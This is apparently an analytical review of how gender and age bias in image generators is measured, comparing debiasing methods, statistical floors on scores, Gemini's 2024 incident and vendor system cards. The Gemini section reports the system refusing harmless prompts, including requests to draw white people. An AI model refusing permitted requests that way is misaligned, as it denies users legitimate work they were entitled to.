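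| Method | Average Δ | Original model | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, one model per profession | 0.28 | 0.57 | Orgad and colleagues |
| TIME | 0.44 | 0.67 | Gandikota and colleagues |
| UCE | 0.22 | 0.67 | Gandikota and colleagues |
| Learned directions | 0.17 | 0.68 | Li and colleagues |
| RespoDiff | 0.14 | 0.68 | *RespoDiff* |
| Two add-on networks | 0.05 | 0.67 | Azam and Akhtar |

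The baselines in the last five rows are nearly equal, which makes the scores look more comparable than they are. Azam and Akhtar's table of averages repeats the figures that Gandikota and colleagues published for the original model and the older methods. It leaves out UCE's score of 0.22 and Li and colleagues' score of 0.17, so the best competing score in it is 0.31.

### How low chance allows the score to go

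Even a perfectly balanced model does not score 0. Suppose that each of N images shows a woman or a man with equal probability. The difference between the two shares then averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√N. The deviation ratio discards the sign of that difference, and the average size of a normally distributed quantity is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected score is therefore

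√(2 / (πN))

| Images per profession | Expected Δ of a balanced model |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.126 |
| 100 | 0.080 |
| 150 | 0.065 |
| 250 | 0.050 |

Averaging over 36 professions does not lower this figure, because the contributions are all positive and cannot cancel out. Sampling noise matters much less for a skewed model, such as one with a true score of 0.68, because chance raises the measured score about as often as it lowers it.

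In the TIME experiments, Orgad and colleagues compared their method with an oracle, the unmodified model with "male" or "female" added at random to each prompt. They treat the oracle as the best result that editing could reach, yet it scored 0.142. That score came mostly from the small samples. They calculated it from eight random seeds at a time, or 40 images across five test prompts, and with that few images even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.126 on average. For six professions, they also report the oracle's share of women over all the seeds. It ranged from 47.5% to 55.8%, an average deviation ratio of only 0.03, which is close to perfect balance. RespoDiff's score of 0.14 is about the same but comes from a test with more images, so it reflects more real skew.

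The formula assumes that chance decides the gender of each image. A program can score lower by using the "female" vector for exactly half of the images, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that they did this. Nine of their 36 professions scored exactly 0.00. Their published scores best fit a sample of 100 images per profession. With samples of that size, independent random choices would produce about three scores of 0.00 on average, and nine or more in roughly 2 of 1,000 such experiments.

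### Where the 0.05 comes from

A balanced model, which generates men and women at random with equal probability, needs about 255 images per profession to average a deviation ratio of 0.05, since 2 / (π × 0.05²) ≈ 255. The main text of Azam and Akhtar's paper defines N as the number of images but does not give its value. A balanced model's average would round to 0.05 or less about 10% of the time with 150 images per profession, and less than 1% of the time with 100.

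There are two likely explanations. The researchers may have used around 250 images or more, in which case the method's results on these prompts are statistically indistinguishable from perfect balance. Or they may have generated women and men in fixed proportions, so the limit from chance does not apply. The paper describes how strongly the add-on networks change an image, but its main text doesn't explain how the program chose the gender for each image.

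The individual scores also vary little, with all eight professions the paper lists scoring between 0.04 and 0.07. In a single run with 250 images and random choices, about a third of the scores would fall in that range, and some would be close to 0 or above 0.10. Scores would vary less if they were averaged over several runs or came from fixed proportions.

A second problem is that Azam and Akhtar list gender scores for the competing method, Li and colleagues' directions, that differ from those in the original paper.

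| Profession | Directions, Li and colleagues | Directions, Azam and Akhtar | Add-on networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Doctor | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Nurse | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Receptionist | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Teacher | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

For teachers, a score of 0.04 means a majority of 52%, and 0.51 means about 75%. Sampling noise can't explain this gap. A score of 0.51 would also mean the method made the images of teachers more skewed, since the original model scored 0.30. The rest of the table matches Li and colleagues' paper, including the gender scores for the original model and UCE and all the race scores. Azam and Akhtar may have retrained the gender vectors and got different results, but they don't explain the change.

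According to the original paper's scores, the two methods do equally well for CEOs, doctors and teachers, with both scoring about as low as chance allows. They differ for nurses and receptionists, where the add-on networks reduce the score from above 0.60 to 0.04. This improvement is large whichever version of the older scores is right.

### Harder prompts

A method may produce balanced images for the prompts its developers had in mind but not for slightly different prompts. Li and colleagues tested this by adding "successful" to each prompt. Their method's average score rose from 0.17 to 0.23, while UCE's rose from 0.22 to 0.52. In 11 of the 36 professions, UCE's images were more skewed than those of the unedited model. For instance, bakers scored 1.00 with UCE and 0.64 without it, and counselors scored 1.00 with UCE and 0.56 without it.

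UCE edits the vector for "doctor", but the text encoder computes each word's vector from the whole prompt, so "doctor" has a different vector in "successful doctor". The word "successful" also contributes its own keys and values, which UCE has not edited. The learned directions act on the image regardless of the prompt's wording.

The size of UCE's decline is less certain, because Li and colleagues took the 0.22 from the earlier paper but obtained the 0.52 by running the published code themselves. The two figures may therefore come from different edited models, and the prompts differed by more than the word "successful". Scoring the same edited model with and without that word would have shown how large the decline was. The comparison with the unedited model is more reliable, because Li and colleagues measured both models on the "successful" prompts. The unedited model averaged 0.70, so UCE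 still removed about a quarter of the skew.

Including "successful" in the prompt also raises the add-on networks' average score, from 0.04 to 0.14 across the five professions in the table above.

In *FairGen*, Kang, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested longer prompts. They used a language model to help write 2,000 prompts on subjects such as healthcare, finance and sport, and used half of them for testing. Many describe a scene, in the style of "A computer programmer works hard in office". Fair Diffusion, which steers each image with a fixed gender direction, reduced gender bias by 34.5% on simple occupation prompts but by only 2.72% on the new ones, from 0.734 to 0.714.

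That collapse is specific to Stable Diffusion 2. On Stable Diffusion XL, Fair Diffusion reduced the score on the same complex prompts by 38%, from 0.730 to 0.452.

FairGen, Kang and colleagues' method, did better, lowering the score by 79.95% on the simple prompts and 68.52% on the complex ones. A language model rewrites each prompt in a female and a male version, and the difference between the noise predictions for the two versions gives a direction suited to that prompt. FairGen also records the genders in its earlier images for similar prompts and favours the less frequent one, which reduces the random variation that independent choices would cause. The comparison somewhat favours FairGen because the researchers trained its language model on other prompts from the same collection.

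Kang and colleagues define bias as the distance between a group's share and its target. With a target of one half, that distance can't exceed 0.5, yet the original model's score is 0.734. The published scores probably use the scale of the deviation ratio, which is twice as large. They also rest on ten images per prompt. With so few, a method that picked women or men at random, and always generated the gender it picked, would score about 0.25. FairGen's score of 0.231 is slightly lower, which is possible only because it keeps count of the women and men it has already generated.

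### What a lower score is worth

Orgad and colleagues argue that image generators are spreading quickly into fields such as marketing and media, where their pictures could reinforce stereotypes. They want a model that makes no assumption about gender when the prompt doesn't specify it. Editing lets the provider make this change without asking users to write longer prompts or paying to retrain the model. Gandikota and colleagues add that cleaning the training data is expensive and can have unexpected effects, such as introducing new biases while removing offensive content. A lower deviation ratio is direct evidence that editing has the intended practical benefit of making someone who asks for a doctor more likely to get a woman than before.

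But the oracle achieves this almost perfectly by adding one random word to the prompt, with no change to the model. A more elaborate method therefore has to be justified by something other than the score. For example, after Orgad and colleagues edited "physician", the model drew only women for "a pregnant doctor", whereas the oracle would change the prompt to "a pregnant male doctor" half of the time. The edit also carried over to surgeons and neurologists, which they had not edited.

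They also checked prompts that state a gender. After edits towards men, 99.7% of the images for "a female [profession]" still showed women, compared with 100% before. When the edit favoured women and the prompt asked for a man, the share showing men fell from 94% to 88.4%. The deviation ratio would be the same even if the edited model ignored the stated gender.

Methods that choose a direction at random have the same weakness as the oracle. Unless the program first checks whether the prompt already determines the gender, it will add the "male" vector when generating half of the images of pregnant doctors. These methods also override the model's associations without removing them. The "female" vector's low success rate with construction workers shows that an association can remain strong even when the average score is 0.17.

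A good gender score can also come with changes in other attributes, including age. Gandikota and colleagues found a link between race and gender in generated images, so a correction for race could also change the gender balance. In sets of 100 images per prompt, men made up 50% of the images for "person", 48% for "a black person" and 96% for "a native american person". If a program balanced those two groups by adding each description to half of its "person" prompts, the share of women would fall from 50% to 28%, and the gender deviation ratio would rise from 0 to 0.44.

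## Google's Gemini in February 2024 and the choice of target proportions

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot and tuned it to show a range of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin. Gemini also often refused to draw white people. Conservative commentators and others accused Google of bias against white people, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), an NPR report. Google stopped Gemini from generating people on Thursday 22 February, as Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The following Tuesday, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing before future launches.

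### Google's explanation

The day after the pause, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes for the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). The tuning that made Gemini show a range of people had failed to allow for "cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

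Raghavan did not describe the tuning, so it is unclear whether Google retrained the model, rewrote users' prompts as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3, or used some other method. The variety probably did not come from the underlying image model, Imagen 2. Google later tested that model on 140 professions with 100 images each, and women made up only 30% of the people whose gender a classifier could identify with confidence. The results appear in *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on the model's successor.

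### Why a parity score would have missed the failure

Audits usually prompt for present-day occupations, so they would not have produced images of the Founding Fathers. With historical prompts, the deviation ratio would have been misleading because it measures distance from equal proportions. If a generator draws 20 Founding Fathers, ten as men and ten as women, the set scores 0, the best possible score. A historically accurate set of 20 men scores 1, the worst. The same problem arises with race, because a set divided equally among the racial groups scores 0 whatever the prompt.

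The formula of Gandikota and colleagues can handle such a prompt because it lets the researcher choose the desired share. If the desired share of men is 1, the accurate set scores 0 and the half-female set scores 0.5. Counting women instead would mean dividing by zero, because their desired share would be 0. But someone first has to decide which prompts need a different target.

Refusals also have no effect on the score, because it is calculated from the people in finished images.

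A test for historical errors has to compare each image with what the prompt implies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for the image generator that replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, describes such a test. Its prompts include "The founding fathers", and the score is the percentage of images in which people have the expected attributes. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and the newer generator 97%. A generator that drew only white men would do well on the Founding Fathers prompt, so this test has to accompany a test of variety on neutral prompts. OpenAI reports both.

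### Equal shares and workforce shares

People disagree more about prompts such as "a nurse", "a surgeon" and "a construction worker" than about historical ones, because hardly anyone wants female Founding Fathers by default. The table compares the two most common targets, using US workforce shares from Gupta and Brown.

| | Nurse | Surgeon | Construction worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the US workforce | 87% | 22% | 4% |
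| Deviation ratio if the images match the workforce | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Workforce gap if half the images show women | −37 | +28 | +46 |
| Chance that four images show only one gender, workforce shares | 57% | 37% | 85% |
| Chance that four images show only one gender, equal shares | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

In these three jobs, a generator that exactly matched the workforce's gender split would have an average deviation ratio of 0.74. One that drew equal numbers of women and men would differ from that split by an average of 37 percentage points.

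The two targets often require the same change. Most open models depict nearly all nurses as women and surgeons as men, so meeting either target means generating more male nurses and more female surgeons. Raising the share of women among surgeons from 0% to 22% brings the images closer to both targets, which conflict only beyond that point. An all-female set of surgeons, such as Gemini's in T2I-BiasBench, exceeds both targets.

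For construction workers, by contrast, the Stable Diffusion versions already came close to the workforce share, while parity would require changing nearly half of the images.

Orgad and colleagues argue for equal shares on the grounds that a model should assume nothing about gender unless the prompt states it. The word "surgeon" applies equally to women and men, and someone who asks for one picture of a surgeon has not asked for it to reflect the labour market. *Imagen 3* gives a similar reason for wanting varied images, that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse", but doesn't set a 50% target. Equal shares also avoid making past hiring the standard for new images.

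The main objection to parity is that pictures also inform people about the world. If half of the construction workers in a collection of images are women, the collection overstates their share more than twelvefold and could hide how few women work in the trade. A supporter of parity can reply that nobody reads a single illustration as a statistic, but that reply also weakens a common argument against skewed images, that they teach people false ideas about who does a job. It is easier to defend parity by arguing that it affects who can see themselves in the pictures.

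Gupta and Brown argue for the workforce target because they are concerned that image generators reproduce historical stereotypes instead of showing who holds these jobs today. People with different political views can check a generator's accuracy against public data, and one that draws no female surgeons is clearly wrong by that standard. Gupta and Brown also measure distance from parity, so accuracy is not their only standard.

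A generator can match the workforce's gender proportions over thousands of images while most users see only the stereotype. If such a generator shows four pictures per prompt, 85% of the people who ask for a construction worker would see four men, and 57% of those who ask for a nurse would see four women. The workforce figure for surgeons also depends on whether it includes trainees.

### Shares that depend on context

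Raghavan defends a target that changes with the prompt. A request for football players or someone walking a dog should produce a range of people, while a request set in a particular culture or period should produce people who fit it. Under such a target, varied images can be right for modern surgeons but wrong for the Founding Fathers, whereas a single percentage would apply the same standard to both.

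OpenAI wants to go further and eventually adapt the people in its images to the user's location. If it did this strictly, an American who asked for present-day workers would see women as 87% of nurses, 22% of surgeons and 4% of construction workers, matching the US workforce. For a user in another country, the system would need that country's figures. OpenAI wants a relevant range of people rather than only the most common kind, so some nurses should be men, but it does not say how many or propose matching workforce figures strictly.

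A user's location can be a poor guide to the subject of the picture. Someone in Berlin may need an illustration of a hospital in Texas. Official statistics also rarely match the words in a prompt. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, compared images from five generators with German employment data, but had to match 151 occupations to a few broad employment sectors. They found no overall exaggeration relative to the German figures. In technical and engineering jobs, four of the five generators showed a smaller male majority than the workforce has. Comparisons with US data have usually found the opposite for such jobs, but the rough matching makes it uncertain how much of the difference comes from the country.

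Setting target proportions by context also requires the system to recognise which prompts imply a gender or an ethnicity, which Gemini failed to do. A generator may also respond to only part of the context. In the 2023 test of surgeons, naming a country in the prompt changed the race of the surgeons shown but did not increase the share of women.

### Leaving the choice to the user

OpenAI also points out that users can name the attributes they want or set personal preferences. The best argument for relying on this is that users know what the picture is for. No default can serve both a construction firm that wants a woman on a poster to recruit women and a teacher who wants to show 4 women among 100 workers to explain job segregation.

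This works only if the system follows explicit requests. Gemini failed by this standard when it refused to draw white people, whatever one thinks of its defaults. Raghavan accepts that a prompt such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that. The suitable measure is the percentage of images that show the requested person, which the deviation ratio does not capture.

Even a system that follows every explicit request needs a default for prompts like "a nurse", "a surgeon" or "a construction worker", which don't specify the person's appearance. It could ask the user first, but that would slow down every request. User control therefore limits the harm from a bad default but doesn't remove the need for a good one. Once a system follows explicit requests and respects historical settings, most of the remaining disagreement is about that default.

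### Do the scores match what people notice?

Klassert and colleagues built a website where visitors compared images from two randomly chosen generators. Each comparison, or battle, showed a prompt and up to four images from each generator. Visitors voted on which set did better on bias, image quality and fit to the prompt, and could also choose a tie or "both are bad". They collected 459 battles in a month, 251 in English and 208 in German.

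The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, a chess system in which a larger rating gap means a higher expected win rate. They also used FairFace to classify faces and scored the images by MAD, the mean distance from equal shares. DALL-E 3 had the best gender score, at 0.195, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.381. These scores correspond to deviation ratios of 0.39 and 0.76.

DALL-E 3 also had the highest overall rating for bias, so it ranked best on both the score and the votes. But FLUX.1-dev came fourth of five in the votes, even though its images were close to an even gender split for the plain English prompts and leaned towards women overall. Klassert and colleagues conclude that the direction of a gender skew made no significant difference to the ratings.

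Ethnicity is another possible explanation, because visitors cast a single vote on gender and ethnicity together. The table compares the share of faces that FairFace labelled as White with the ratings, which come from a statistical model fitted to all the votes.

| Generator | White faces, English prompts | Bias rating, English | White faces, German prompts | Bias rating, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
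| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 1050 | 46% | 1157 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 70% | 1061 | 81% | 957 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 1033 | 97% | 961 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 954 | 94% | 925 |
| Playground 2.5 | 91% | 902 | 88% | Not tested |

In English, the two generators with the most White faces had the two lowest ratings. In German, DALL-E 3 had by far the fewest White faces and by far the highest rating. With so few generators, this is only suggestive, but visitors may well have rated FLUX lower because of the ethnicity of its faces, despite its gender balance. Separate votes on gender and ethnicity would have shown whether they did.

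Klassert and colleagues also highlight that Midjourney beat DALL-E 3 in the English votes even though its images were more skewed. Its 11-point lead is tiny, implying that it would win about 52% of decided battles, and the 251 English battles provide only about 25 for each pair of generators.

Visitors were asked about bias, which the study defines as how the mix of people compares with "existing societal expectations", whereas the MAD measures distance from equal shares. A visitor who expects most construction workers to be men could reasonably prefer the set with the worse MAD. The partial agreement therefore shows that images with a better parity score do not necessarily look less biased to the people using the product, but it does not show that the score is faulty.

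Four images are also too few to judge one occupation by either method. If the MAD treats each prompt's four images separately, as *DALL-Eval* does with its nine, a perfectly balanced generator would average 0.19 on prompts that show one person, almost the same as DALL-E 3's 0.195. The study compares the generators with a "random" baseline that works out at about 0.08, and reports that none reached it. A perfectly balanced generator would probably not have reached it either with so few images, although the group prompts, which show several faces per image, would lower its expected score somewhat.

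### Do skewed pictures change beliefs?

Votes show which images people prefer but don't measure whether the images influence them. Gupta and Brown warn that skewed images can reinforce stereotypes at scale, and Klassert and colleagues warn that users may trust biased images without noticing the bias. Neither study tests whether these effects occur.

In the search-engine experiment by Kay and colleagues, viewers' estimates of the share of women in an occupation rose by about 0.7 percentage points when the results showed ten percentage points more women. If generated images worked the same way and the effect grew in proportion, increasing the share of women in images of surgeons from 0% to 22% would raise viewers' estimates by about 1.5 points, and increasing it from 0% to 50% for construction workers would raise them by 3.5.

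These effects are small, and applying them to image generators is speculative. They follow a single viewing of search results, while people may see generated images for years. Repetition could add to the effect, or viewers could stop paying attention. The experiment supports a modest effect on estimates of who does a job, but leaves open whether pictures affect aspirations or how people treat workers. Pictures could influence whether a girl considers becoming a surgeon, or whether a patient takes a female surgeon seriously, without changing anyone's estimate of the workforce. The experiment also gives some support to both sides of the dispute about targets, because pictures that move beliefs towards the truth in one job could move them away from it in another.

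### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI published gender figures for two image generators in March 2025, but none for age. The newer one, built into GPT-4o, is not a diffusion model. The prompts asked for individuals, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", or for groups, such as three construction workers.

| Measure | DALL-E 3, individuals | GPT-4o, individuals | DALL-E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
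|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| Prompts with both genders in 20 attempts | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

OpenAI writes that its data do not imply a single correct balance, but also that it wants to increase the entropy. Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 at equal shares, so parity gets the best score even though OpenAI does not adopt it as a target.

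The second row of the table is a much weaker test. A generator passes with either one woman or ten among 20 surgeons, although the deviation ratios are 0.90 and 0. Passing is even easier with images of groups, because each attempt shows several people. If a generator made 20 images of three construction workers each and matched women's 4% share of the workforce, at least one woman would appear in 91% of such sets.

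For individuals, GPT-4o still failed this weak test on more than half of the prompts. A generator that matched the US workforce would show both genders in a set of 20 images 94% of the time for nurses, 99% for surgeons and 56% for construction workers. Its entropy would average about 0.5 over the three jobs, compared with GPT-4o's 0.27. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used different prompts, but it suggests GPT-4o's pictures of individuals were less varied than the workforce in these jobs.

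A set with 21% women has an entropy of 0.74, so the published 0.27 for GPT-4o must be an average over individual prompts whose results were much more skewed. For two genders, entropy is never lower than 1 − Δ, so the average deviation ratio must have been at least 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.83 for DALL-E 3. By this measure, GPT-4o improved on DALL-E 3 but was no closer to parity than Stable Diffusion 1.4 was on the WinoBias professions.

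The DALL-E 3 figures conflict with the results of two independent tests. Hammad and Sowah found more women than men in most professions, and Klassert and colleagues found roughly equal numbers. Different prompts and changes to how DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites them could explain the conflict.

OpenAI's more recent *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, do not repeat the measurements and contain no figures for gender or age. They focus on blocking prohibited material, such as sexual or violent images. The larger 2.5 model showed the user a prohibited image in 1.09% of tests with prompts designed to produce one. That rate does not measure stereotyping, such as drawing every surgeon as a man.

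### What Google has published

Google's most detailed figures come from the 2024 paper *Imagen 3*, which compared the new model with the one behind the Gemini incident. Unlike OpenAI, Google included age. The first three rows of the table come from the test on 140 professions, and the rest from general prompts for people.

| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, professions | 30% | 36% |
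| Women who look under 35, professions | 94% | 86% |
| Men who look under 35, professions | 64% | 60% |
| Women, general prompts | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| People who look 30 or younger, general prompts | 55.6% | 58.2% |
| General prompts with only one gender | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| General prompts with only one age group | 36.2% | 25.9% |

In the profession test, women were more likely than men to look under 35 in both models. The difference narrowed only from 30 to 26 percentage points.

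The tests do not clearly show that Imagen 3 became more balanced in age overall. In images of professions, the share of people who looked under 35 fell from about 73% to 69%, based on the figures for women and men. With general prompts, the share who looked under 30 rose slightly, moving further from an even split. These results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different prompts and age boundaries.

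The largest improvement is the fall in prompts whose images showed only one gender, from 50.0% to 15.5%. Many more prompts produced images of both women and men, though their shares weren't necessarily close to equal. The result depends on how many images each prompt produces. If 10% of the people a generator depicts are women, four images will show only men 66% of the time, and 20 images only 12% of the time. Google's figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's for this reason, and because the prompts differ.

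Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) states that a specialised team evaluated "representation" but gives no results, measure or target. Three later Google DeepMind cards, *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), also contain no gender or age figures. All three advertise "historically accurate scenes", but none reports how often the people in those scenes have the right gender or ethnicity. They do publish detailed ratings for text rendering, photo editing and infographics.
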